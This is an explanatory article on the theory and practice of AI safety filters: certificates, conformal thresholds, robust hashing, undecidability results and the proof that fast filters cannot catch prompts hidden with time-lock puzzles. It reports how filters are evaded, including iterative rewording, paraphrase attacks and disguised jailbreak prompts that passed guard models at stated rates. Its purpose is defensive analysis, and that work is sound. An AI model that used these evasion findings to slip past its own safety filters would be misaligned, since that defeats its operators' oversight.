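A benchmark score covers only the texts in the benchmark, so an operator who wants assurance about untested texts needs a proof. Researchers have proved three kinds of guarantee relevant to filters, and they differ in which inputs they cover.

| Guarantee | What it states | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric | The filter blocks every point in a given region of embedding space | All points in the region, whether or not any text maps to them |
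| Statistical | The filter misses at most a chosen share of new forbidden texts | Random draws from the source of the texts used to set the threshold |
| Metric | The filter blocks everything within a stated distance of a listed item | All inputs, including those that people design to defeat the filter |

### The embedding gap

It is trivial to prove geometrically that a similarity filter blocks every point in its caps, because the filter is defined that way. Knowing which texts have embeddings there is hard. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, call the mismatch between a region and the sentences it should represent the embedding gap. Most points in a region correspond to no sentence, and a sentence with a different meaning may also have its embedding there.

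The team measured the gap using small neural networks that classify sentence embeddings. One had to recognise questions such as "Are you a robot?", which a chatbot may have a legal duty to answer truthfully, and another had to recognise medical questions. They drew a cube around the embedding of each known example. They then used a verifier, a program that analyses all the points in a region at once, to try to prove that the network classified the whole cube correctly. They also generated thousands of rewordings, mostly by adding typos and by deleting, repeating or reordering words, and counted how many fell inside the cubes.

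| Region | Robot questions: regions proved | Robot questions: rewordings inside | Medical questions: regions proved | Medical questions: rewordings inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubes extending 0.005 each way | 89% | 2% | 98% | 0.09% |
| Cubes extending 0.05 each way | 0% | 38% | 5% | 28% |
| One box around the whole class | 0% | 51% | 0% | 37% |

The smallest cubes are easy to verify but contain few rewordings; those for medical questions contained 10 of 11,209. Larger cubes are harder to verify because a single misclassified point anywhere in the cube makes the proof fail. These networks take 30 numbers as input, so a cube ten times as wide has 10³⁰ times the volume.

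Some of the failures occurred because the verifier uses approximations. An exact verifier proved 38% of the wider medical cubes instead of 5%, but still only 2% of the wider cubes for robot questions.

### Regions built from rewordings

Casadio and colleagues got a better trade-off by shaping each region around rewordings. They embedded an example and several rewordings of it, then drew a close-fitting box around their embeddings. The exact verifier certified 12% of these boxes for robot questions and 62% for medical ones. Training the networks on the worst points in such boxes raised the figures to 45% and 82%.

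The boxes contained 48% of the rewordings of robot questions and 29% of those of medical questions, but these shares include boxes that the verifier couldn't prove. In a later test with more varied rewordings, the proved boxes alone contained at most 22% of the robot rewordings and 71% of the medical ones. The medical figure may be too high. It is close to the share of medical boxes that the verifier had proved, 73%, as it would be if the team had counted the same rewordings it used to draw the boxes. The paper uses the same notation for both sets of rewordings.

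Rewording a sentence can also change its meaning. When two people checked a sample of rewordings written by a language model, they found that the original label still applied to 70% to 88% of them, depending on the person and the dataset. A box drawn around the other rewordings may enclose the wrong meaning, and the verifier could not detect this.

Casadio and colleagues measure such mistakes by the embedding error, the share of regions that contain at least one sentence from the wrong class. The highest value was 0.09%, or 3 of 3,400 boxes, and the medical boxes had no errors. One box for questions about robot identity contained "You a chump", a rewording of "Are you a chump?"

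The error count varies between networks even when the boxes are the same, so it probably includes only proved boxes. If so, the rate was 3 in about 744, or 0.4%. That is still low, but regions that contain few sentences of any kind will also contain few wrong ones. The test could also only find errors among sentences the team had generated.

### Boxes around harmful activations

Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, applied geometric certificates to guard models. They trained three, starting from BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and ran 10,000 toxic exchanges through each. For each exchange they recorded the model's activations x just before its final step, which computes

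score = σ(w · x + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The guard model flags an exchange if its score is above a threshold. The function σ only converts the weighted sum into a number between 0 and 1. It always increases, so the lowest score in a region occurs where the weighted sum is lowest. In a box where coordinate i runs from lᵢ to uᵢ, each coordinate can take its worst value independently of the others, which gives

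z_min = Σᵢ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b

If σ(z_min) is above the threshold, the classifier flags every point in the box. The formula also works for a similarity filter with one prototype, where the weights are the prototype's coordinates and b is zero.

Suppose w = (2, −1), b = 0 and the threshold is 0.5. Two harmful examples have activations (0.3, 0.2) and (1.0, 0.8). Their weighted sums are 0.4 and 1.2, so they score 0.60 and 0.77 and the classifier flags both. The smallest box around them runs from 0.3 to 1.0 in the first coordinate and from 0.2 to 0.8 in the second. The lowest score in the box is at the corner (0.3, 0.8), where the sum is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 and the score is 0.45. This is below the threshold, so the box fails even though the classifier flags both examples.

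Kezins and colleagues tried a single box around all the harmful activations, rotated to fit them closely, and then a set of smaller boxes around clusters of them. Both versions failed for all three classifiers because the boxes contained points that the classifier would pass.

The boxes also missed many harmful exchanges. In a separate test, the team built them from 9,900 of the harmful exchanges and checked how many of the remaining 100 fell inside. For the Llama classifier, a single box captured 23% and smaller boxes captured at most 28%, even though this classifier had the highest AUROC of the three, at 0.9937. The GPT-2 classifier's AUROC was only 0.8229, but its single box captured 83%.

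The researchers conclude that the larger model spreads harmful content over a wide area. The number of dimensions probably accounts for much of the difference, though. In any one direction, a new value has a 2 in 9,901 chance of being lower or higher than all 9,900 earlier ones, which would put it outside the box. Llama-3.1-8B's activations have 4,096 coordinates. If they were independent, the chance of staying inside the box in all of them would be

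(1 − 2/9,901)^4,096 ≈ 0.44

With the 768 coordinates of the standard GPT-2, the same calculation gives 86%, close to the observed 83%. So a box in thousands of dimensions can exclude more than half of new examples even when they come from the same source as the old ones.

### Does an uncovered point matter if no text maps to it?

The failing corner in the worked example might not be the activation of any text. If so, nobody could exploit it, and the failed certificate would reflect the choice of box more than a weakness in the classifier. Kezins and colleagues can't rule this out directly, because they have no way to turn a point back into text.

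They reply that the boxes already contain real misses. The lowest scores among the 10,000 harmful exchanges were 0.070 for BERT, 0.002 for GPT-2 and 0.003 for Llama, against thresholds of 0.48, 0.37 and 0.80.

That settles whether the classifiers miss harmful texts, but the evidence comes from ordinary testing. The single box was built to contain all 10,000 examples, so it had to fail once one of them scored below the threshold. Even the tightest convex region around the examples would have failed. A linear score over that region is always lowest at one of the examples, so scoring the examples is enough to decide whether the region passes.

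Even if the Llama box had passed, the proof would have covered only the quarter or so of new harmful exchanges that fall inside it. The proof would also start from the activations, so it would not cover how the rest of the model turns a reworded text into activations. Kezins and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and also that they have no certificate for kinds of harm missing from the examples.

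### Mixture certificates

The team's other method fits a Gaussian mixture to the harmful activations instead of a box. Within a cluster with mean μ and covariance Σ, the weighted sum follows a bell curve with mean w · μ + b and variance wᵀΣw. The certificate is the share of this curve above the threshold, averaged over the clusters and weighted by their size. If a cluster's curve had a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.8, 89% of it would lie above a threshold of 0.5, which corresponds to a weighted sum of 0.

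| Classifier | Mixture certificate | Harmful exchanges caught in a test of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 55% | 86% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80% | 100% |
| GPT-2 | 90% | 85% |

These percentages describe the fitted curves, so they are guarantees about real texts only if the curves fit. GPT-2's certificate is higher than its measured catch rate. With only 100 exchanges, the difference could be chance, but nothing in the method prevents a certificate from being too high. When the team lowered BERT's threshold to 0.13, its certificate rose to 1.00, even though at least one of the exchanges used to fit the mixture scored 0.070, below that threshold.

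The researchers set the lower threshold at the lowest score among the 100 harmful test exchanges, so it caught all of them, but it missed some of the full 10,000. The expected number of misses from such a threshold can be calculated exactly from ranks, without assuming that the scores follow a bell curve.

### A threshold with a chosen miss rate

Suppose an operator collects 999 forbidden texts, scores each one with the filter, and sets the threshold at the tenth-lowest score. A new forbidden text from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. The filter misses it only if it takes one of the ten lowest places, so

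P(miss) ≤ 10/1,000 = 1%

A threshold at the k-th lowest of n scores gives a miss rate of at most k/(n + 1), and ties can only reduce this rate. The bound requires only that the old and new texts be exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. It holds for any encoder, any shape of the concept and any distribution of the scores.

*Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) uses a form of conformal prediction to decide when to cut off a conversation in which someone is manipulating a chatbot into producing forbidden content. The method sets its threshold using malicious conversations, and the paper proves that at least a chosen share of new malicious conversations will end before the user sees anything unsafe.

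The filter's scoring rule must not depend on the texts used to set the threshold. A stored example has a similarity of 1 to itself, so an operator who used the stored examples to set the threshold would set it far too high.

The 1% is also an average over all the sets of 999 texts that the operator might have collected. For any one set, there is about a 46% chance that the true miss rate is above 1%. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) describes an alternative, the Neyman-Pearson umbrella algorithm, which chooses the rank of the score used as the threshold so that the error rate stays below the limit with high probability. With 999 texts, a threshold at the fifth-lowest score keeps the miss rate below 1% with about 97% confidence.

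No finite sample can guarantee a miss rate of zero unless the filter blocks everything. Setting the threshold at the lowest score among n sampled forbidden texts guarantees a miss rate of at most 1/(n + 1), so a guarantee of at most one miss in a million requires at least 999,999 texts. In the peanut example, a threshold of 0.38 catches all three forbidden requests but guarantees only that the filter will miss at most 25% of new ones.

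### What the guarantee costs

A guarantee on misses does not limit false alarms. Zhang and colleagues point out that a system that ended every conversation immediately would satisfy their guarantee. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) applies the same argument to false alarms. It sets a phishing filter's threshold using 2,000 legitimate emails, which limits the share of legitimate emails the filter flags but not the share of phishing emails it misses.

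In their tests, the conformal threshold caught less phishing and spam than an ordinary tuned threshold. Using suspicion scores from the language model Claude Sonnet 4 and a target of 1%, the ordinary threshold flagged 4.0% of legitimate emails and caught 93.8% of the phishing and spam. The conformal threshold flagged 0.8% and caught 87.5%. With GPT-4o, the catch rate fell from 88.7% to 56.4%. GPT-4o gave only ten distinct scores, so there were few places to put a threshold. A similarity filter's scores are much finer, so it should not lose detections for that reason.

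An operator who wants both guarantees needs a threshold low enough for the forbidden sample and high enough for the permitted one. Such a threshold exists only if the two sets of scores barely overlap. In API7's tests, the scores overlapped heavily with four of the five encoders, so an operator would probably have to choose which error to control.

### When users respond to the filter

The rank argument fails when people choose their wording based on the filter's output. Someone who rewrites a request until it passes has selected a text that scores below the threshold, so that text will be near the bottom of the ranking rather than equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places.

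Even blind retrying is enough to find a wording that passes. If each new wording independently had a 1% chance of passing, 20 wordings would give an 18% chance of at least one success, and 300 would give 95%. Wordings of the same request are not independent, but a user who notices which changes help can do better than blind retrying. Without any such search, paraphrasing already flips many verdicts of trained guard models.

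Bista and colleagues state that when the source changes, the guaranteed error rate rises from α to α + ε. Here ε is the total variation distance between the old and new sources, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. The same reasoning applies to misses. If half of all forbidden requests came from people who had adapted to the filter, ε could be as high as 0.5, and a guaranteed miss rate of 1% would rise to 51%.

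Zhang and colleagues argue that exchangeability is a weaker assumption than it looks. In their setting, whole conversations must be exchangeable, but the turns within them need not be. A developer could hire randomly chosen teams to attack the model, and each attacker could adapt freely from one message to the next. The guarantee would then cover new conversations by attackers from the same pool.

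This covers attackers who adapt to the chatbot's answers during a conversation. It covers attackers who get cut off by the filter, learn what triggered it, and start a new conversation only if the hired attackers faced the same filter and could also start again. The developer can collect fresh attacks and set a new threshold, but attackers can then adapt to that one.

### When the forbidden set is a list plus a distance

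Operators can guarantee that a filter will work against people who adapt to it when they can define the forbidden set without reference to meaning. Suppose a food company must keep its chatbot from revealing 500 secret recipes, and it defines a forbidden text as one within 20 letter changes of any of them. A computer can calculate this edit distance exactly, as the number of letters someone must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. A filter that compares each output with all 500 recipes therefore blocks every forbidden text and nothing else, even if people know how the filter works.

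If the listed items are large or sensitive, the operator may not want to keep them on every server. Property-preserving hashing compresses each item x into a short code h(x), so that two codes are enough to tell whether the items have some relation, such as being close together. Compression makes some mistakes inevitable. Traditional methods guarantee only that mistakes are rare for pairs chosen without knowledge of h, so the guarantee does not cover inputs chosen by someone who has studied the hash function.

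Boyle, LaVigne and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Property-Preserving Hash Functions*, introduced the stronger requirement that even someone with a full description of h must be unable, with any realistic amount of computing, to find a pair of inputs on which the comparison gives the wrong answer. They met it for Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two bit strings differ, but only by allowing the comparison to give either answer for pairs that are neither clearly close nor clearly far apart.

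One construction by Boyle and colleagues takes many overlapping sets of positions from a string and compresses the bits in each set into a separate code. Suppose a string has 1,000 bits and each set contains 20 positions. About 90% of the sets will match if two strings differ in 5 places, but only about 1% will match if they differ in 200. Counting the matching codes therefore shows whether the strings are close. Boyle and colleagues choose the sets so that this works for every pair of strings, not just typical ones.

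They compress each set with a collision-resistant hash function, for which nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same code. An attacker would have to find such a pair to fool the comparison, so the guarantee depends on a cryptographic assumption. Boyle and colleagues prove that almost any useful property needs such an assumption, and that some simple properties, including which of two numbers is larger, don't allow this kind of compression.

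Later work removed the uncertain zone. *Property-Preserving Hash Functions from Standard Assumptions* (Fleischhacker, Larsen and Simkin, 2021) gives a robust hash for an exact Hamming threshold, assuming that certain lattice problems are hard. *Nearly Optimal Property Preserving Hashing* (Holmgren, Liu and colleagues) shortens the codes with a method borrowed from error correction. The method uses two codes to reconstruct the positions at which the strings differ, if there are at most t, and then checks the answer with a second hash.

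They also prove that for strings of n bits, the code must be longer than log₂(n choose t) bits. For a million bits and a limit of t = 100 differences, this bound is about 1,470 bits, so the code can be much shorter than the string.

The choice of distance matters because a small change to an input can be large under some distances. Inserting one letter at the start of a text shifts every later letter, so the Hamming distance can be large even though the edit distance is 1. Cropping or mirroring a picture changes most of its pixels. *Property-Preserving Hashing for ℓ₁-Distance Predicates* (2025) extends the approach to ℓ₁ distance, the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding numbers such as pixel values, but its robustness covers only one of the two kinds of error. It leaves a robust hash for Euclidean (straight-line) distance as an open problem.

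### Why meaning is not such a distance

Edit distance is often a poor measure of difference in meaning. "Satay sauce with peanuts" and "satay sauce without peanuts" are three letters apart, but only the second is safe for a customer with a peanut allergy. "Groundnut stew" and "peanut soup" are spelled very differently, yet both are forbidden. An edit-distance limit wide enough to include the stew would also include thousands of harmless dishes.

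A metric guarantee for meaning would need a rule that correctly decides whether two texts are close enough in meaning. Casadio and colleagues argue that no computer can effectively calculate semantic similarity in general, so no perfect embedding will exist. A learned measure of similarity can stand in for such a rule, but people can then attack the measure. For example, Apple designed NeuralHash to detect known images of child sexual abuse by giving similar images matching codes. Holmgren and colleagues recount that people found ways to produce completely different images with matching codes.

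Holmgren and colleagues mention a common workaround of describing each object by a list of yes-or-no features and counting the features on which two objects differ. Robust hashing then protects the comparison of the lists, but not the step that produces them. If a recipe for groundnut stew gets "no" for "contains peanuts", an exact comparison will still give the wrong answer.

An operator could also define a text as forbidden if its embedding lies within a fixed angle of a stored example. A similarity filter would then bound the forbidden set exactly. But with the recipe assistant's two stored examples and threshold of 0.47, that set would include the cookies made with sunflower-seed butter and leave out the groundnut stew.

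## Which limits apply to every filter?

Some failures of similarity filters come from measuring distance, and another kind of filter could avoid them. Other failures affect every filter with the same information or computing time.

| Limitation | Filters it affects |
|---|---|
| A round blocked patch also covers permitted neighbours | Filters that compare distances to stored examples |
| Two requests with the same embedding get the same decision | Any filter that reads only that embedding, including a trained classifier |
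| Permitted answers from separate conversations can add up to a forbidden one | Any filter that judges each exchange on its own |
| No program can always predict what another program will do | Every filter, if the policy concerns what programs do |
| Some harmful prompts take longer to recognise than the filter has | Every filter much faster than the model it protects, for some models |

An ideal encoder would let a threshold describe any concept, but a computer would still have to calculate the embeddings, so the limits on computation in the last two rows apply to that encoder too.

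### Rice's theorem

Suppose a company's coding assistant must never supply a program that deletes customer records. No checker can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether running it would ever delete those records.

Any program P that leaves the records alone can be extended to delete them after P finishes. The extended program deletes the records only if P finishes, so a perfect checker could determine whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do that for every program. For example, P might search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stop when it finds one. To classify the extended program correctly, the checker would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that no such number exists.

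Rice's theorem, which the mathematician H. G. Rice proved in 1953, is more general. It covers every question about what a program does, rather than how its code looks. If the answer is yes for some programs and no for others, the question is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case.

Glukhov and colleagues applied the theorem to text filters, noting that chatbots read and write programs as text. If a policy forbids programs because of their behaviour, a perfect filter would have to solve an undecidable problem, whether or not the filter is itself a language model.

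### What follows from undecidability

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) considers a model that can produce every finite text and a filter that always reaches a decision. In this setting, a filter that makes no mistakes exists if and only if some algorithm can decide which texts the policy forbids. If no algorithm can, every filter makes infinitely many mistakes. If a filter made only finitely many, an operator could add them as exceptions, and the corrected filter would be perfect.

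Many policies are decidable, such as a ban on a fixed list of phrases, which a program can search for. Amer and colleagues extend the theorem to messages that lead a reader to do something harmful, but only for an imaginary reader who carries out any program exactly, with unlimited time and memory. A cook following a recipe is not such a reader, so the result doesn't make the recipe assistant's policy undecidable.

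Even when a policy is undecidable, a filter can err only by blocking too much. The coding company could pass only programs that contain no command able to delete data. If its list of such commands were complete, no program that deletes records would get through. But the filter would also block harmless programs that contain a delete command but never run it. Amer and colleagues prove that any filter that catches every forbidden text under an undecidable policy must wrongly block infinitely many permitted ones. A similarity-based deny filter can also let forbidden text through, because it passes anything far from its examples.

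The company could also monitor the program while it runs. Software that checks each command and can block it prevents every deletion and interrupts nothing else, because it doesn't need to predict what the program will do.

### Texts of limited length

Real models have a maximum output length, so they have a finite number of possible outputs. A perfect filter therefore exists in principle for every policy, since it could store a list of the forbidden outputs. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that Rice's theorem technically doesn't apply to such systems.

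The list is of little practical use because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^4,699 texts of 1,000 tokens. For an undecidable policy, no single algorithm can produce the right filter for every maximum length. The theorem does not rule out a short, perfect filter for a particular system.

Undecidability doesn't imply a minimum average error rate either. For any traffic, some finite set of texts makes up more than 99.9% of it. A filter that stored the right decision for each of those texts and blocked everything else would never pass a forbidden text, and would wrongly block less than 0.1% of the traffic. Amer and colleagues use this argument to show that a filter for an undecidable policy can be accurate on average. They add that a low average error rate is weak evidence about losses caused by people who search for the filter's mistakes.

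Limits on length can leave a problem solvable but very hard. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, consider AI agents that write and run programs, and ask whether an agent will ever run one that behaves like a known dangerous program. With limits on the agent's context and running time, the question is decidable but PSPACE-complete. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time, and most computer scientists believe they have no fast general solution. This too is a worst-case result, so a particular agent may still be easy to check.

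Glukhov and colleagues also prove an impossibility result for outputs of limited length. They assume that a user may know any reversible code, that the model can write its answers in that code, and that a forbidden text remains forbidden when encoded. Any harmless-looking text could then be an encoded forbidden text, so a filter that sees only the output has to block everything or nothing. Under these assumptions, a lentil soup recipe is forbidden because someone might have a code in which it means peanut brittle. The result doesn't apply to policies that forbid a fixed set of texts regardless of what a reader can decode, or to filters that see the user's request as well as the answer.

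### Approved templates

As an alternative, Glukhov and colleagues suggest restricting exchanges to approved templates, which are sentences that the operator writes in advance with blanks for details. An email assistant might have a template for scheduling a meeting, with blanks for the attendees, date and time. A classifier picks the template that best fits the user's message.

The operator can check every template because there are so few. If the model always gives the same answer to the same input, the operator can replace it with a lookup table of prepared answers. A classification mistake then does much less damage. If an encoder mistakes groundnut stew for lentil soup, the customer gets an approved recipe for lentil soup.

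The blanks in the templates weaken this guarantee. A template that asks for a recipe is harmless until someone writes "groundnut stew" in the blank, so the operator would also need a list of approved dishes. Checking for forbidden combinations takes a lot of work, since 100 templates allow 10 billion sequences of five requests. The assistant also can no longer answer harmless questions that nobody foresaw.

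### Filters much faster than the model

Operators usually want a filter to be fast and cheap to run, so they make it much smaller than the model it protects. The model may then be able to interpret requests that the filter cannot. For example, API7's English deny list missed more forbidden requests when they were in Chinese, but a chatbot that handles both languages would still have understood them. A better encoder could fix that weakness, but Ball, Gluch and colleagues proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) that no filter much faster than the model can fix every weakness of this kind.

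Their theorem applies to any language model M, any highly varied source of innocent prompts G, and any list of harmful prompts that makes up a small enough share of all possible prompts of that length. Under a cryptographic assumption, there exist another model M′ and another source of prompts G′ such that:

- M′ responds exactly as M does to nearly all innocent prompts from G.
- For every harmful prompt on the list, G′ can produce prompts to which M′ responds almost exactly as M would respond to the harmful one.
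- No filter much faster than the model can tell the prompts from G′ and the innocent prompts apart much better than by guessing.

If M takes about t steps per token, "much faster" means far fewer than t^ε steps, where ε is a fixed number between 0 and 1. If ε were 0.5 and M took a trillion steps, the theorem would cover filters that take far fewer than a million.

The last condition limits how far a filter's catch rate can exceed its false-alarm rate. If the limit were one percentage point, a filter that blocked 1% of innocent prompts could catch at most 2% of the harmful ones. Its AUROC would be at most about 0.51, and its FPR@95 would be at least 94%.

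The cryptographic assumption is that time-lock puzzles exist. These are quick to create but take a long sequence of steps to solve, and using many processors at once doesn't make solving them much faster. Someone who stops early can't learn the solution. Ball and colleagues use a design from 1996 that has no formal proof of security, though cryptographers have decades of experience with it.

### How far does the theorem reach?

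M′ is a new model that the researchers construct for the proof. In *Lecture 18*, their notes on a lecture by Gluch, Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) stress that the theorem doesn't show that any model already in use has this weakness. In *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, the published version of the paper, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) argue that an outside body that can't inspect a company's model needs a filter that works for any model. One model that defeats the filter is enough to show that it fails this requirement. They also cite a 2025 attack, inspired by their idea, that obtained harmful answers from several public chatbots.

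Their own experiments are weaker support. They tested two guard models, Llama Guard 2 and ShieldGemma, on 1,097 prompts designed to get around safeguards. Llama Guard let through 34% and ShieldGemma 79%. When the researchers disguised the prompts so that recovering them took some work, Llama Guard let through 66% to 88% and ShieldGemma 78% to 92%, depending on the disguise. But the theorem concerns harmful prompts that look just like innocent ones, and these disguised prompts look nothing like ordinary messages. An operator could refuse all such text without understanding it, as an allow filter probably would.

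The theorem also requires a very large difference in speed. It doesn't cover a filter that always takes a fiftieth of the model's time, because t/50 exceeds t^ε for large t. Ball and colleagues conclude that resources for safety "must match or exceed" those for capability, which goes further than the theorem. Marinov and Fitzgerald note that the theorem doesn't rule out a filter as powerful as the model, although such a filter might still be open to attack, and its operator would find it as hard to trust as the model.

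Approved templates avoid the problem in another way, because the proof applies only when innocent prompts are highly varied. A choice among 100 templates without blanks carries less than 7 bits of information, which is far too little to meet that condition.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, classes input and output filters as black-box methods because they don't use the model's activations. The probes that Kramár and colleagues built for Gemini do use them. The theorem doesn't apply to such probes because they can draw on computation the model has already done, but they may still fail to detect some of the information the model has extracted.

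Ball and colleagues prove a separate theorem for filters that read the model's answers, and it covers even some filters slower than the model. But the proof uses a definition of harm that can take more time to apply than either the filter or the model has. A ban on peanut recipes is different, because a reader can check a plain list of ingredients in seconds. Ball and colleagues agree that output filtering is easy when harm is easy to recognise.

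Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, looked for a comparable limit in practice. As they gave filters more queries, the estimated rate of harmful answers fell and then levelled off above zero for every model. But they used keywords to identify harmful answers, so some of the remaining cases may be harmless answers that contain those words. The rate might also still reach zero beyond the range they tested.

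### A small encoder in front of a strong model

Undecidability is hardly relevant to the recipe assistant. If the coding company used a filter to predict what programs do, a similarity threshold and the largest guard model would both be wrong about infinitely many programs.

The theorem on fast filters is more relevant to a small frozen encoder. An encoder typically processes a text in one pass through a fixed number of layers, while a model that reasons before it answers may make thousands of passes, each depending on the one before. Because a time-lock puzzle requires consecutive steps, running the encoder on more processors or storing more examples would not make up for its fewer passes. For the model and prompts in the theorem, every threshold would therefore do little better than guessing.

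A trained classifier that used the same embeddings would do no better on those prompts, and neither would any other filter of similar speed. The theorem is therefore no reason to prefer one of them to a threshold. On ordinary inputs, though, filters of similar speed can differ considerably. Kadadekar's linear classifiers separated safe from unsafe answers much better than similarity to the average safe answer did, using the same frozen encoders. The classifiers had the advantage of also learning from unsafe examples, but they needed no larger encoder and no access to the model's internal states.

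## Which jobs suit a similarity threshold?

A similarity threshold can be useful without bounding a forbidden concept. It can look for something much narrower, such as copies of one known text. It can also serve as a first filter whose alarms only send requests to a slower, more careful check, so a false alarm uses some extra computing time but the user still gets an answer.

### Known items and near-copies

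The established use of a similarity threshold is matching known illegal images. PhotoDNA, which Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed in 2009, turns a picture into a short code that changes little when someone resizes or recompresses the picture. Online services compare the code of each uploaded picture with the codes of known images of child sexual abuse. People have already judged those known images, so the software only has to find copies of them. It can't detect new images of abuse.

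An embedding filter can do the same job for text if the threshold is high. In API7's tests, every encoder caught all the near paraphrases. The food company with 500 secret recipes could block any output whose similarity to one of them is above, say, 0.9. Edit distance gives a firmer guarantee against close copies, but an embedding filter may also catch a recipe the chatbot has reworded sentence by sentence. Poor handling of negation matters less here than usual, because a secret recipe with one "not" added still reveals most of the recipe.

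### Newly reported wordings

When someone reports a forbidden wording that got through, the operator can store it as an example and block it within minutes. If the filter scores by highest similarity, a new example can only enlarge the blocked region, so the operator can compare it with last month's permitted requests and list those it would have blocked. The operator can also trace each later block to a particular example and undo it by deleting that example. Retraining a classifier, by contrast, may change its decision on any request.

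Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the slower route of retraining a classifier. The AI company guards its model Claude Fable 5 with trained classifiers, which hand suspicious requests to a less capable model. To reduce false alarms in biology, its staff rewrote the classifier's rules, consulted experts, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. This took several weeks and cut biology-related handovers by about 85%. Editing a list of examples could hardly have done that, since the staff had to change which requests the classifier flagged across a whole field.

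Training can also block a specific attack. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a new classifier blocks one technique for bypassing Fable 5's safeguards in over 99% of cases. That figure covers only a technique the company already knew about. A stored example would probably do much worse against variations, since API7's filters missed many attempts that pursued the same goal in unrelated words. An operator could still use one as a stopgap while training something better.

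### Why an alarm should rarely block by itself

Suppose 1 prompt in 10,000 is forbidden, and a filter catches 95% of forbidden prompts and flags 1% of permitted ones. A million prompts then contain 100 forbidden ones, of which the filter catches 95. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 permitted prompts. The share of alarms that are right is

95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%

If the filter blocked everything it flagged, it would refuse about 105 permitted requests for each forbidden one it stopped. Its false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.0095% for half of the requests it flagged to be forbidden.

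The same filter is much more useful for choosing what a second check should read. The flagged prompts make up 1% of the traffic but contain 95% of the forbidden prompts. About 1 in 106 of the prompts the second check reads is forbidden, compared with 1 in 10,000 across all traffic.

These figures depend on how common forbidden prompts are. Among accounts already under suspicion, where perhaps 1 prompt in 10 is forbidden, 91% of the filter's alarms would be correct. A high threshold meant to catch near-copies would also raise few false alarms, because unrelated texts almost never come that close to a stored one by chance.

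In the peanut example, no threshold sorted all five requests correctly. But a review threshold of 0.35 would send all three forbidden requests and the sunflower-seed cookies to the second check, and let the lentil soup through. The second check could read the whole conversation, including what the customer had said about allergies.

If the first check costs c₁ per request, the second costs c₂, and the first passes on a share f of requests, the average cost is

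c₁ + f · c₂

A cheap first check therefore saves money as long as f is small. But forbidden requests that the first check misses never reach the second. To measure how often this happens, the operator has to send the second check a random sample of unflagged requests.

### Routing by topic

Embeddings usually represent a text's subject better than its purpose, so topic is a natural basis for choosing which texts to examine more closely. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports that OpenAI uses a fast classifier to determine only whether content relates to biology, then runs a classifier that uses more compute on the content that does. OpenAI's first classifier is a trained model, but a similarity threshold could do a rougher version of the same job.

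When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it deliberately blocked almost all biology queries on the basis of topic alone, so that it could release the model for other uses while it refined the classifier. The less capable model answered those queries instead. After the August update, requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to that model.

### A learned distance to listed concepts

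An operator who needs more accuracy than a frozen encoder provides can train a small layer on top of it and keep the list of examples. *Latent Guard* (Liu, Khakzar and colleagues, 2024) does this for image generators. It compares a prompt with a list of forbidden concepts such as "murder" and blocks the prompt if its similarity to any of them passes a threshold.

When checking a prompt for a concept, the trained layer gives more weight to the words related to that concept. In "a man gets murdered", it would give little weight to "a man" when checking for "murder". This should reduce the dilution that affects averaged embeddings. A language model wrote the training prompts in pairs, such as "a man gets murdered" and "a man gets kissed", so that the layer could learn which part of a prompt made it unsafe.

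The table shows AUROC for concepts used in training.

| Test prompts | Frozen CLIP distance | Latent Guard | Latent Guard trained without safe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contain the listed word | 0.697 | 0.985 | 0.922 |
| Use a synonym | 0.587 | 0.914 | 0.607 |
| Replace the word with text optimised to mislead the encoder | 0.504 | 0.908 | 0.587 |

On synonyms, the frozen distance was little better than guessing, and training on unsafe prompts alone hardly helped. Most of the improvement came from adding safe prompts.

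Liu and colleagues also tested 145 concepts that were not in the layer's training data. Once these concepts were on the list, the AUROC for synonyms was 0.913, so an operator can add a concept without retraining. With 578 concepts listed, the filter added about a millisecond per prompt, because the image generator had to run the encoder anyway. A plain word list was slightly more accurate on new concepts when the prompt contained the exact word (89.5% against 86.7%).

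Latent Guard also did better than an ordinary safe-or-unsafe classifier with the same architecture and training prompts. On two collections of prompts from other sources, its accuracy was 79.4% and 70.1%, compared with 73.7% and 65.4% for the classifier. This is good evidence for keeping a list, although the team tuned the threshold on each collection, so one fixed threshold would probably do worse. The list also has to be long, since accuracy fell to 56.0% and 59.6% with only a quarter of the concepts on it.

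### Comparing a prompt with groups of neighbours

*Disciplined Diffusion* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares each prompt with both harmful and benign examples. A small trained network first adjusts the prompt's CLIP embedding. The system then finds the 11 nearest harmful examples and the 11 nearest benign ones, and a second small network turns the two sets of similarities into a score. If the score indicates harm, the system generates the image but blurs the parts that match the harmful examples.

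Using several neighbours can prevent a mistake caused by one word. The nearest neighbour of a prompt about a man licking a woman's hair was an explicit concept, but with a score based on 11 neighbours, the guardrail did not intervene.
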